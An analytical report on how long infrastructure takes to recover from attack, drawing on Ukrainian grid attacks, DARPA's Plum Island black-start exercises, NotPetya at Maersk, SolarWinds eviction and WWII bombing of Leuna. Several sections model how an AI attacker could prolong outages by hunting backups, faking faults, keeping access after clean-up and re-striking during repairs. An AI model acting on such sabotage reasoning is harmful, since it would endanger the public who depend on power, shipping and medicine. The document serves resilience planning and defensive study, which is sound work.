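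Operators restoring a large grid also need a model of it to judge which lines and loads they can safely connect next. If they lose the computers that normally maintain the model, engineers can spend weeks building models by hand for tens of thousands of points on the grid, from incomplete data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have developed a prototype that builds these models in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. A utility could therefore avoid much of the delay if it prepared a clean laptop and a recent copy of its grid data in advance.

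Drained backup batteries could also delay recovery. The imaginary utility's substations need battery power for their controls, protection and breakers, and a drained battery can take up to 24 hours to recharge to a usable level. In 2015 crews arrived long before battery drain could matter much, but in the 75-hour case some batteries would probably run out before anyone came.

A more capable attacker could push a company towards the bottom of the table. The 2015 attackers had to learn three different control systems, one for each company, and E-ISAC was more impressed by their ability to do this patiently over months than by their tools. An AI system might study many more networks at once and reach more of the substations in each. It might also avoid the programming errors that made the attack on the relays fail. It would still need to test its attack on the right equipment or an accurate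 simulation of it. When Salazar and colleagues tried part of the 2016 malware on real devices, it worked on the brand that the attackers had apparently tested and failed on the others.

A wider intrusion is also harder to hide. Idaho National Laboratory identified 48 signs of the 2015 attack that appeared over a period of up to 575 days before the blackout, and judged that staff could fairly easily have noticed 34 of them. If each company independently had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in time, the chance that at least one would notice is 27% with three companies and 96% with thirty. A single warning only helps if the other companies hear about it and act, and an AI that moved from entry to attack in days would leave much less time for them to do so.

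### Restarting a test grid on Plum Island

Neither Ukrainian attack forced a black start, and neither attacker is known to have cut the power again while crews were restoring it. DARPA's RADICS programme tried to rehearse a black start in which an attacker cuts the power again during restoration. The programme began with $77 million in funding and aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. It held seven exercises before it ended in 2020, several of them on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island.

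The best-documented exercise is the fourth, which took place from 1 to 7 November 2018 and involved more than 100 people. The organisers built a small grid with its own overhead lines, substations housed in trailers, and 40 or 50 breakers. They divided it between two fictional companies, Utility A and Utility B, each with its own control centre. Grid operators from real utilities had to restart it from a diesel generator, extend power from one substation to the next, and supply a disused laboratory that the scenario treated as vital to national defence. Inflatable tube figures on the laboratory showed whether it had power.

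Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, reports that the exercise assumed the power had been off for a month, so every backup battery was flat. Participants also had to assume that hackers had compromised the utilities' control networks and field equipment. A red team playing the attackers kept launching new attacks as the operators made progress. Seven research groups tried out tools for finding infected equipment, isolating healthy parts of the grid and working out what the malware did.

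Utility B first restored power to the laboratory by manual operation, as the Ukrainian companies had done. The operators then connected the two utilities, and by the sixth day both were supplying the building. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that they had synchronised the two grids but were struggling to keep them stable. The organisers also planned a data-wiping attack for that day, which forced participants to rebuild a substantial part of their network settings.

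Then an attack knocked out Utility B. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) says that the operators did not quite have to start over, because Utility A was still running, although it was also under attack. They had to route power from Utility A to the building, substation by substation, and the building had power again by the end of the seventh day. The press accounts of the exercise describe no other major loss of restored power, and DARPA's summary of the whole programme does not give the number of such losses in the other six exercises.

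The earlier estimate of how interruptions lengthen a black start assumed that operators lose all their progress at each interruption. Here a second energised grid preserved much of that progress, so keeping separate islands running for longer may be a good defence against re-attack.

The possibility of an attack was enough to cause some of the delays. The researchers spent one day of the seven-day exercise investigating an ordinary quirk of the grid that they had mistaken for the red team's work. In the backlog model, false alarms like this reduce repair capacity *r* without the attacker doing anything, and an attacker who understood this could imitate harmless faults or cause them on purpose.

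Experts were also scarce. Many of the tools worked only when their inventors came to adjust them, which meant waiting an hour or two for a ferry. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, said the wait could be days or more in a real blackout, because a few specialists would have to travel between many sites. He also warned that operators who re-energised a line without securing its network connections risked more trouble. Rushing repairs could therefore increase *a* as well as *r*.

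Some of the defenders' tools measured physical effects of the current directly instead of relying on the grid's digital messages, so a false reading on a control screen could not affect their measurements. The defenders' emergency communications also ran on networks separate from the internet. These advantages would be hard for any attacker to remove. The tools still depended on conditions in the field, though, and rain grounded a balloon that was supposed to detect live equipment from the air.

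### How much the exercises can show about recovery time

The 2018 exercise is not evidence that operators can restart a grid under attack in seven days, because the red team was trying to find the limits of the tools, not to keep the building dark for as long as possible. It adapted as a real attacker would, making its attacks harder if the operators did well. It had prepared about ten days' worth of attacks for the seven-day exercise, partly so that it would have some left for the next one. Defense One concluded that the operators were almost certain to meet their goal by a narrow margin.

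The test grid was also tiny, and the operators had dozens of researchers helping them with one priority building. A national grid has thousands of substations and far fewer experts for each. On the other hand, few real attacks would begin with every battery flat and the attackers having so much access to the defenders' networks. The exercise is more useful for showing what slows crews down than for estimating how long a recovery would take.

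Later exercises addressed some of these weaknesses. By the sixth, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (2020), three utilities had to restore their own sections of the grid and combine them while under attack. In the seventh, a five-day exercise in October 2020, utility volunteers and National Guard members operated the tools themselves. If ordinary crews can use such tools, the shortage of specialists would delay recovery less.

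DARPA noted that responders still had no good way to examine an infected grid device, find out what the malware was doing and repair the device. It also noted that removing a device from the grid for inspection was difficult. The US Department of Energy has continued the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse, with the first full-scale one in 2022, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

### GridEx

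GridEx, which E-ISAC runs every two years, tests coordination on a much larger scale. More than 370 organisations took part in the most recent one, GridEx VIII, on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). A discussion exercise for executives followed on 20 November. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) says the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats.

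The North American Electric Reliability Corporation published its lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the report draws on both the main exercise and the executives' discussion to offer observations and recommendations for improving the response to cyber and physical attacks. GridEx rehearses emergency plans and does not restart a live grid, so it cannot measure how long restoration takes. It can expose problems that a single island cannot, such as hundreds of organisations needing information or help at once.

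Daily Energy Insider reports that after the previous exercise, in 2023, the executives recommended, among other things, backup voice and data communications, better arrangements for energy markets during long disruptions, and closer coordination with federal governments. Backup communications would have helped the Ukrainian companies in 2015, when the attackers disrupted their telephones. Such backups matter most during manual operation, because crews at different substations have to agree on what to connect next.

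## The NotPetya malware of 2017 and the problem of rebuilding from trusted copies

On 27 June 2017, malware known as NotPetya, hidden in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, began destroying data on computers. It reached at least 65 countries, and Idaho National Laboratory estimates the damage at about $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed Russia, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018).

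The Ukrainian utilities attacked in 2015 restored power long before they repaired their computers, because crews could close breakers by hand. A shipping line or a drug manufacturer can do less by hand, so it has to rebuild its computers sooner. To rebuild them safely, it needs copies of its software and data that the attacker has not touched.

### How one update reached so many firms

*NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), reports that about 80% of businesses in Ukraine used the tax program M.E.Doc. The attackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc and hid code in the program's updates. Foreign firms with Ukrainian offices installed the updates too. One infected update came out on 22 June, and the malware lay dormant for five days before spreading through victims' internal networks.

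NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in Windows and partly with stolen passwords. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said the shipping company had already fixed the flaw. But an administrator with access to the whole network had logged in to the infected server the day before, which gave the malware a password that worked almost everywhere.

NotPetya's victims included Maersk, the drug manufacturer Merck, the food company Mondelez and the delivery company TNT Express. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) also lists Ukrainian ministries, banks and metro systems, and an American hospital group. The malware also hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state companies, which suggests that the attackers had little control over where it spread.

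### Maersk's losses and recovery

Maersk had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. NotPetya spread through its network in seven minutes and disabled its computer systems worldwide within about an hour. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* reports the damage listed by Banks, the tech chief: 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. Cranes or gates had problems at 17 of the company's 76 port terminals.

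Maersk's hardest loss to repair was Active Directory, the service that determines who can log in to which systems. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, held copies of this directory. Maersk had set them up so that each could be restored from the others, and nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Staff found backups of most other servers, but without the directory they had no easy way to recover the company's data.

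One domain controller survived because a power cut had disconnected its office before the attack. Steinberg and colleagues place the office in Ghana and describe an employee taking the hard drive to Nigeria, where a colleague collected it and flew to Britain. But Banks and Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, both said the office was in Lagos, Nigeria. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks estimates that the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

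Even so, Maersk needed nine days to restore Active Directory. Powell thought it should have taken 24 hours, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Without the surviving copy, the restoration might have taken about five weeks.

The best-known figure for Maersk's recovery comes from its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who said in 2018 that staff had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Other accounts, including one by Deloitte, a consulting firm that helped with the work, put the end of the recovery later.

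| What was working again | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active Directory | 9 days | The Daily Swig |
| Maersk's most automated port terminal | 9 days | Deloitte |
| 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | 10 days | ITPro |
| All global applications | 13 days | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Core computer systems | 5 weeks | Deloitte |
| Everything | nearly 2 months | Steinberg and colleagues |
| Everything, by Banks's account | 3 months | Infosecurity Magazine |

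A planner who used the ten-day figure for the whole recovery would underestimate it by a factor of about six to nine. Ten days was still fast for the installation itself. According to CIO Dive, Snabe said a rebuild of this size would normally take at least six months.

### Outside help and work on paper

Banks believes he saved eight to ten days by choosing to rebuild the infected machines from scratch instead of waiting for antivirus companies to find a way to clean them. He said Microsoft had worked out how to decrypt individual machines, but that doing this tens of thousands of times was impractical.

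As many as 600 people worked at the recovery centre in Britain at any one time. Banks also spoke of 10,000 extra staff from Deloitte and IBM. That is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's figure of just over 130 for its own team, unless he was counting everyone who helped in local offices. Companies that NotPetya had not hit lent engineers to Maersk. Maersk bought laptops from high-street shops but could not find enough USB sticks to send the new installation to all its offices. So Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte let Maersk send the installation over their networks to their own local offices, where staff copied it onto USB sticks.

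Meanwhile, Maersk's employees kept records on paper and took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail. Maersk had lost its record of what was in its containers, so staff at the ports had to check them and worried especially about medicines that could spoil. Snabe said shipping volume fell by 20%. Banks said 95% of containers still arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the forms later.

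Maersk's recovery is strong evidence that people can improvise, because the company had no plan for losing all its computers. But much of the improvisation relied on other organisations whose computers still worked. An attack that also disabled messaging services, port authorities and large technology firms would remove some of the workarounds that Maersk used.

### Why other firms might take longer

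Merck lost $870 million, according to Steinberg and colleagues, and FedEx, the parent company of TNT Express, reported $400 million in costs. Maersk initially estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, though Banks later put the figure at $700 million. These sums do not measure how long each company took to recover, because a day without medicine production and a day without container bookings cost different amounts.

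Recovery probably depends a great deal on the type of work. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) reviews research and incident reports on ransomware in manufacturing. A factory can rebuild its servers and still be unable to schedule work, trust the computers that program its machines, or release finished products. A port can accept customs forms a month late, but a drug manufacturer cannot responsibly ship a vaccine before checking its quality records. Merck would therefore have had less room to improvise than Maersk, even with the same number of broken computers. Paper is probably also a worse substitute for computers at a delivery company than on a container ship, because a delivery company has to track many small consignments for different customers.

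Maersk's executives also credit their openness, which persuaded customers, ports and other companies to help. Powell said several other large victims were less open. He and Banks had reason to favor this explanation, but the customs arrangement supports it.

The damage also depended on how each company had arranged its network. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) argues that Maersk could have confined the damage to its Ukrainian business by separating its national networks. Maersk's staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but nobody carried it out, and completing it did not count towards the pay of the executives responsible.

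### The clean rebuild problem

A clean rebuild requires a copy that the attacker has not altered. In one respect, such a copy was fairly easy to identify after NotPetya, because the malware displayed a ransom note on the computers it had encrypted. A hidden intruder leaves no such notice, so responders have to determine when the intrusion began and which copies predate it.

Idaho National Laboratory warns that backups made after malware has altered a system will impair its recovery. The NotPetya attack came only five days after the infected update, but Tim Roxey told the 2018 National Academies workshop that owners of industrial control systems took an average of 100 days to notice an intruder. A utility that took 100 days and kept backups for 90 would have none from before the intrusion. If it kept them for a year, it would have a clean copy, but staff would have to re-enter or check more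 than three months of changes.

A backup is also vulnerable if it stays connected to the network. After NotPetya, Banks concluded that companies should no longer treat online backups as safe. Maersk's storage network had escaped infection, but the index of its backups was on an infected server.

A buyer can check a downloaded installer or update by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the hash the vendor publishes. A match shows that the file is the one the vendor released, but attackers may have altered the software before its release, as they did with M.E.Doc.

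Replacement equipment has the same weakness because it arrives with software already installed. Heather Adkins, then Google's director of information security, told the workshop that her own computer contained more than 20 pieces of firmware, the built-in software that runs individual components, and that she knew almost nothing about them.

Checking everything is possible but slow. Adkins described a small organisation that replaced all its hardware, reinstalled all its software and verified all its data by hand after a state's spies broke in. It had to close for a month. In 2011, hackers compromised the systems that hosted the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and responders verified 15 million lines of code. According to a note in the proceedings, even this would probably fail against a sophisticated adversary.

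At Maersk, Deloitte's team checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten days. At that pace, checking all 4,000 would take about 33 days, over three times as long as Snabe said the installation took. Other teams may have checked the rest, so this estimate only illustrates how checking could become the bottleneck.

A few missed machines can undo a rebuild if malware spreads from them again. Suppose responders rebuild *n* machines, and each has a probability *q* of remaining infected. The chance that all are clean is

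(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If responders must rebuild 3,500 servers and have a 0.1% chance of missing each one, they have only a 3% chance of cleaning them all. If one missed server can reinfect all the others and responders start again each time, they will need 33 attempts on average, or about eleven months at ten days per attempt. If they divide the servers into ten sealed-off groups and rebuild the groups in parallel, they will need about three attempts on average to clean every group, or roughly a month. Eleven months is too pessimistic because real responders would learn from each failure, but dividing a network can still shorten recovery as well as limit the initial damage.

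A factory can also resume limited production before its whole network is restored. Chiu recommends identifying the smallest set of trusted systems, data, procedures and suppliers it would need to do so safely. Such planning does little to speed up full recovery, but it could greatly shorten the wait for the first useful output.

### Evicting an intruder who may be watching

The SolarWinds compromise of 2020 shows how much longer this work can take when the intruder is hiding. According to HealthITSecurity's *DHS CISA Shares Remediation, Risk Guidance for SolarWinds Compromise*, attackers added malicious code to updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring software, released between March and June 2020, but the campaign became public only in December. The US government later attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Because the intruders were spying and not trying to cause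 outages, the case provides no restoration time for an essential service.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies in *Emergency Directive 21-01* to disconnect Orion immediately and to wait for further instructions before rebuilding the affected machines and reconnecting them. On 14 May 2021, about five months after the disclosure, CISA published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, which gave detailed instructions for the agencies with the most serious intrusions.

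The first stage was an investigation with no fixed length. Agencies had to trace which passwords the intruder could have obtained and which machines those passwords opened. If they could not show that all the activity was harmless, they had to assume the intruder had the most powerful passwords on the affected server. They also had to discuss their plans on separate systems, because an intruder inside the network might otherwise read about the eviction before it began.

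The eviction itself then required agencies to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. The order of the steps mattered. For example, staff had to reset a master credential in Active Directory twice, finishing the first reset before starting the second. They also had to rebuild altered machines, change passwords and compare the software on network devices with trusted copies from the manufacturers. CISA thought the safest choice in many cases was to rebuild everything.

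CISA advised agencies to reconnect to the internet only when their leaders were confident in what staff had done, and warned that new discoveries could add tasks. The work continued after agencies reconnected, with a further 60 days of tightening control over administrators' accounts. Alder, in *The HIPAA Journal*, quotes CISA's warning that agencies needed to stay watchful for weeks because the intruder had shown "extreme patience". Excluding the investigation, the schedule lasts more than two months, although agencies could use their networks for most of that time.

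Agencies could not safely delete malware before investigating. At the National Academies workshop, Adkins said that attackers can notice when responders remove malicious files and may switch tactics instead of leaving. Rebuilding one system may drive them to another part of the network. Responders therefore have to choose between acting before they understand the full intrusion and leaving the intruder in place while they investigate.

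Waiting makes less sense against a saboteur than against a spy, because an intruder who is already shutting down pumps or opening breakers can do more harm each day the investigation continues. Grid operators may have a third option, which is to disconnect their control computers and supply power manually while they investigate. Organisations that cannot work without their networks have to stop work or accept the risk. The same decision arises when the intruders are AI agents, as they were at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

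### What a deliberate attacker could change

NotPetya destroyed whatever Windows computers it could reach, whether or not they mattered for recovery. It left Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and backup storage intact. After Maersk disconnected its network, there were no reported attacks on the rebuilt systems. An attacker that wanted to prolong the outage could have spent the five days between the update and the attack looking for backups and the systems needed to restore them.

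Doing that everywhere would have been a huge job for people. Banks said NotPetya hit 7,000 companies, and each would have arranged its backups differently. AI agents might be able to study thousands of networks at once, which would remove one of a human team's main limits. But searching for backups creates activity that defenders might notice. Idaho National Laboratory found about twenty signs of NotPetya that Maersk's staff had a relatively good chance of spotting during those five days, and a longer search would presumably produce more.

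An attacker cannot reach a disconnected copy over a network. It could corrupt the data before it is copied, but to leave no clean version, it would have to stay hidden until the company had discarded every older copy. Adkins said Google measured how often it could recover data from its backups, while many organisations only counted how often backups finished. Regular test recoveries should reveal damaged data, though they might not reveal hidden malicious code.

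The story of the African domain controller also makes survival by chance sound less likely than it is. If each of 150 servers independently has a 1% chance of being offline at a given moment, the chance that at least one is offline is 78%. The attacker could wait for that server to reconnect, but defenders can keep it from reconnecting by shutting down the network first. Maersk shut down its network in about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, or six to eight hours according to Banks, while the power cut in Lagos lasted 48 hours.

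Companies can also learn from an attack. By November 2018, Maersk had introduced a system that automatically disconnected suspicious machines. Banks said that related malware infected an employee's computer in Russia that month but affected no other device on the network. He acknowledged that the two attacks were not identical. An adaptive attacker would also look for ways around such a system.

Paper procedures are harder to sabotage because they don't rely on software that an attacker could corrupt. But they are slow, and they need people who know the work and partners who will accept paper. The ports' customs concession lasted four weeks. Customs authorities might be less willing to extend it for months or grant it to every shipping line at once.

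## The bombing of German ball-bearing and fuel plants in 1943 to 1945

American and British bombers kept returning to Germany's fuel plants in 1944 and 1945 as workers repaired them, whereas nobody attacked Maersk's new systems while staff were rebuilding them. The largest fuel plant, at Leuna near Leipzig, averaged 9% of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. In 1943, by contrast, American bombers badly damaged the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt but didn't return for four months, and German arms production hardly suffered.

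Both results come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The US Secretary of War set up the Survey in November 1944. Its staff followed the armies into Germany to inspect bombed plants, collect company records and question nearly all the surviving German leaders.

### How Germany coped without Schweinfurt

Engines, guns and most other machines with turning parts need ball bearings, and factories around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's. Two hundred American bombers attacked the factories on 17 August 1943, and their output in September was 35% of its earlier level. If factories elsewhere kept up their usual output, Germany lost about a third of its ball-bearing production.

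The Americans lost 36 of the 200 bombers, and 62 of 228 (27%) when they attacked again on 14 October. At that rate, a force would have about a fifth of its aircraft left after five raids. The air force stopped sending bombers that deep into Germany without fighter escorts.

The German government used the four-month gap to give one official unlimited priority for workers and materials and to begin moving production to other sites. The bombs had wrecked buildings but done much less harm to the machine tools inside. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. Imports probably helped less. According to a post in *daylight strategic bombing german ball bearings*, an online forum discussion, Sweden supplied about 10% of German needs through 1943. This is weak evidence, and because Germany was already receiving those bearings before the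 raids, only an increase could have made up for lost production.

Bearing production took about a year to recover, returning to its earlier level by autumn 1944 despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production, so the armies waiting for tanks and aircraft experienced practically no outage.

WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories* attributes most of the fall in Schweinfurt's ball-bearing output to the decision to move production elsewhere. Dispersing the aircraft industry also caused part of the drop in fighter production in late 1943, but it made the industry much harder to stop. In the last week of February 1944, the Allies dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants, yet in March the German air force accepted more new aircraft than it had in January.

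### Leuna's repairs and the gaps between raids

The Leuna plant turned coal into petrol, lubricants and chemicals on a site more than two miles long. The Allies raided it 22 times, beginning on 12 May 1944, in 6,552 bomber flights that dropped 18,328 tons of bombs.

*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), apparently a reprint of work by the Survey's Oil Division, includes a log of the raids. The table gives nine entries from the log, with output as a percentage of normal daily production.

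| Raid | Estimated recovery after the raid | Days until the next raid | Output just before the next raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | restart in 10 days | 16 | 8% |
| 28 May | 70% in 22 days, 100% in 84 | 40 | 76% |
| 7 July | 80% in 14 days | 13 | 53% |
| 20 July | 70% in 14 days | 8 | 35% |
| 28–29 July | 20% in 17 days, 65% in 120 | 26 | 0% |
| 24 August | 25% in 30 days, 70% in 180 | 18 | 0% |
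| 7 October | 20% in 20 days, 58% in 90 | 26 | 20% |
| 12 December | 19% in 30 days, 35% in 60 | 33 | 15% |
| 14 January 1945 | 18% in 60 days, 70% in 270 | 80 | 20% |

The 40-day gap in June occurred because the bombers were supporting the Normandy landings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell* calls it a respite for Leuna. It was the only gap long enough for a nearly full recovery. In July the gaps shrank to 13 and then 8 days, and the plant was operating at a lower level before each raid than before the previous one. The two raids of 28 and 29 July hit the plant with 291 tons of bombs, more than the previous four raids combined, and estimates of repair time rose from weeks to months.

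A simple calculation shows how much the gap between raids matters. Suppose each raid stops production for *d* days, after which output climbs steadily and reaches normal on day *R*. If a raid comes every *T* days, with *T* between *d* and *R*, average output as a share of normal is

(*T* − *d*)² / (2*T*(*R* − *d*)).

Leuna's recoveries in July 1944 roughly fit *d* = 3 and *R* = 20. With those values, a raid every 20 days holds average output to just over 42% of normal, a raid every ten days to 14% and a raid every five days to 2%. A single raid in a year would leave that year's average at 97%.

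Leuna's 22 raids came about 16 days apart on average. At that interval the formula gives an average output of about 30%, but the plant managed 9%. Uneven gaps between raids, such as the long one in June, and raids that missed the plant would both have raised the average, so repairs must have become much slower as the campaign went on. The estimates in the table also suggest this. In the backlog model, the bombers were raising *a* and lowering *r* at the same time.

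Two raids of similar weight suggest how much slower recovery became. On 20 July, 87 tons of bombs exploded in the target area, and the estimated time to return to 70% was two weeks. On 24 August, 75 tons exploded there, and the estimated date for reaching 70% moved from early December, under the plan made after the July raids, to late February. A raid that might have delayed recovery by two weeks in July therefore delayed it by about eleven in August. Some of the difference may be due to luck in what the bombs hit, since the August raid damaged the waterworks and the gas plant. But a plant with unrepaired damage throughout also has fewer spare units and fewer ways to reroute water, steam and power.

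### Work, not equipment

The bombs did little harm to Leuna's most valuable machinery. Thick walls protected the high-pressure compressors, and the plant had so many parallel units, including 65 gas generators, that losing a few hardly mattered. The raids stopped production mainly by breaking pipes, sewers and cables. The first raid caused more than 250 major breaks. Workers could repair them with materials they had, so *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* describes the loss as more of working hours than of equipment.

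Kelly (2023), in *The United States Army Air Force Bombing Campaign Against the Leuna Synthetic Fuel Plant*, came to a similar conclusion from German, American and British archives. Repeated raids eventually left workers unable to keep the plant's water, steam and power supplies in repair, but never seriously damaged its main machinery. An attacker that can keep attacking can therefore keep a plant down for most of a year without destroying anything irreplaceable.

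*The nine lives of Leuna* (Torrey, 1945) describes several things that slowed repairs at the Leuna fuel plant. After the late July raids, managers needed two weeks to draw up a repair plan. About a sixth of the bombs that fell in the plant did not explode at once, and after one raid it took 17 days to remove 142 of them. When workers restarted the plant, gases that had mixed in broken pipes sometimes exploded and caused new damage. Nearly 6,000 men were repairing Leuna on the morning before the second raid, and only about half came back afterwards.

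Better shelters seem to have helped with that last problem. Workers panicked and missed work after the first two raids, but morale was generally good later. Torrey reports no casualties inside the plant during the heavy December raids. Over the whole campaign, bombs killed 301 workers, about 1% of the workforce.

Edmund Geilenberg, the official in charge of repairing Germany's fuel plants, had 150,000 workers by September 1944 and as many as 350,000 by late autumn, although some of them were dispersing plants or building new ones underground. According to Parramore (2012), in *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry*, he took skilled workers from tank and locomotive factories and used parts meant for the underground plants to repair those above ground. Crews restored plants to full production in six to eight weeks at most, but bombers put them out of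 action again within two or three weeks. The Leuna plant used about 10,000 slave labourers, so the German figures overstate how many workers a free country could send to a site that bombers were likely to hit again.

### Was it the repetition?

Comparing Schweinfurt with Leuna doesn't isolate the effect of repeated strikes. The Allies dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on the ball-bearing target over the war, two thirds as much as on Leuna, so tonnage can't account for most of the difference in outcome. But Germany could stockpile bearings, use other types or make them in scattered workshops, while synthetic fuel came from a few huge plants that were hard to divide. Fuel stocks helped for only about six months, after which the armed forces were limited to what the plants could produce.

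Comparisons within the fuel industry are more informative. In August 1943, American bombers attacked the refineries at Ploesti in Romania once, with heavy losses. Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* says the attack shut them down for less than two months, and deliveries kept rising until April 1944. When bombers attacked repeatedly in 1944, monthly output fell from 186,000 tons to 81,000 in May, and according to Parramore the refineries had stopped producing before Soviet troops arrived in August. The force was also much bigger in 1944, so repetition does not account for all of the difference.

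One raid in June 1943 closed the synthetic rubber plant at Hüls for a month. The plant was back to 72% of capacity after three months and to full production after seven. But in summer 1944 its output fell sharply again because bombers had knocked out the Ruhr fuel plants that supplied its gas. Germany's largest rubber plant, at Schkopau, lost production in the same way because it needed hydrogen from Leuna.

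Total output from the synthetic fuel plants fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June 1944 and 17,000 in September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*. By Parramore's figures, output of all finished oil products, including those refined from crude, fell less steeply, to 281,000 tons in September, about a third of the April level.

### How well the raids were timed

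From May 1944, Allied planners tracked repairs with aerial photographs and, according to the Air University History Office, attacked each plant again as it neared full production. In *BDA*, a history of bomb damage assessment, Ehlers (2005) credits the photographic analysts with a crucial part in the campaign. They could evidently recognise a plant that was only partly working. Leuna was in partial operation when British bombers attacked it in January 1945, according to the caption to a pair of reconnaissance photographs in IBCC Digital Archive's *Leuna synthetic oil plant*, and its output is listed in the log as 15%.

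But the raids in the log don't look precisely timed. In the 19 entries after the first raid, Leuna was above 60% of normal output only once and was producing nothing in nine. Cloud cover often determined when the bombers could fly and whether they hit anything. On 2 and 8 November they dropped 1,822 tons of bombs, of which about one ton exploded in the target area. Over the whole campaign, only about a tenth of the bombs aimed at Leuna fell inside the plant.

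Bombing Leuna while it was idle was sometimes a waste. The raid of 11 September did not delay the existing repair plan, presumably because much of what it hit was not due back in service soon. Two days later, another raid damaged the waterworks and several compressors and set the plan back by four weeks. Good reconnaissance would have reduced the amount of bombing needed, but the Allies could spare the extra raids, and even badly timed ones kept Leuna from recovering as long as there were enough of them.

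The fuel industry recovered a little when the weather turned and repair crews could work under cloud. Total output of finished oil products rose from 281,000 tons in September to 337,000 in November. Parramore thinks the industry would very possibly have collapsed in October or November, instead of January, if winter had come later. His explanation fits the Leuna plant's log, which shows production rising from zero in early October to 28% by 20 November.

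### What historians dispute

The victors wrote the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, and American air commanders had an interest in showing that bombing worked. But the Survey gains credibility from its heavy use of German company records and from stating plainly that the ball-bearing raids had failed.

Historians disagree more about the fuel campaign's effect on Germany than about its effect on the plants. John Mosier objects that the Survey ignored the loss of the Romanian oilfields to Soviet troops in August 1944, and Robert Pape argues that losing Romanian and Hungarian oil, not bombing, crippled German production. The importance of those fields is also uncertain. The Survey says that Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, while *German Developments in the Production of Synthetic Liquid Fuels*, which draws on a joint British and American mission,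 puts their share at half at the peak in late 1943 and early 1944.

Parramore, a retired US Air Force officer working on the service's doctrine, defends the bombers. His best argument is that the synthetic plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 30,000 in July, before Romania fell, and that Soviet troops did not take the Hungarian fields until about a month before Germany surrendered. This argument seems right for aviation fuel but is less convincing for the total fuel supply, where Romanian crude mattered more.

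The effects of bombing transport are harder to separate from those of bombing the fuel plants. Heavy attacks on railways and canals began in autumn 1944, and several fuel plants in the Ruhr stopped production at the same time. They may have run out of coal or had no way to ship their fuel, but Parramore found no records that show why they stopped. Ehlers cites Alfred Mierzejewski and Gerhard Weinberg, who both consider the destruction of the railways the decisive factor in the collapse of the German war economy.

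The dispute changes little for Leuna. The plant's output had already fallen to zero in August 1944, before the main transport campaign, and American troops did not reach it until April 1945. The lesson about re-attack and repair therefore holds despite most of the dispute, but the evidence does not support the claim that re-attacking one industry can defeat a country.

### Which Allied advantages an AI attacker would need

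The Allies needed control of the air before they could bomb the same targets repeatedly. By spring 1944, long-range escorts had destroyed enough German fighters and killed enough experienced pilots to make this possible. Torrey counts 128 bombers lost over Leuna out of 6,630 sent, or about 2%, compared with 27% on the second Schweinfurt raid. Even so, more than 26,000 airmen of the US Eighth Air Force, which flew most of the Leuna raids, died in the war as a whole.

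An AI attacker working through computer networks would have no crews to lose, and could replace a deleted agent with another copy. But it could run out of access, because when defenders close a route, they close it to every copy. Ukrainian operators did this in 2015 when they took their control systems offline. The nearest equivalent to control of the air is access that survives the clean-up. Without it, an AI could probably damage a plant, as the 1943 raids did at Schweinfurt, but not keep undoing the repairs, as later raids did at Leuna.

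The AI would also need to know what crews had repaired. This could be easier than it was in 1944, when clouds could block aerial photographs. A utility's public outage map is available in any weather, and an intruder who could read the crews' messages would learn more than any photograph shows. But defenders can mislead an attacker with decoys. On several of the early raids on Leuna, more bombs fell on its decoy plants than on the real one.

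An AI might not need nearly as great a tonnage of bombs as the Allies dropped, because much of that made up for poor aim. It would still need a way to cause damage that takes a lot of work to repair. Wiping computers can do that, as Maersk found, but it may delay the return of service by only a few hours where crews can run the equipment by hand. Breaking pipes and cables at hundreds of sites would take explosives, drones or human accomplices, which are much harder to copy than software.

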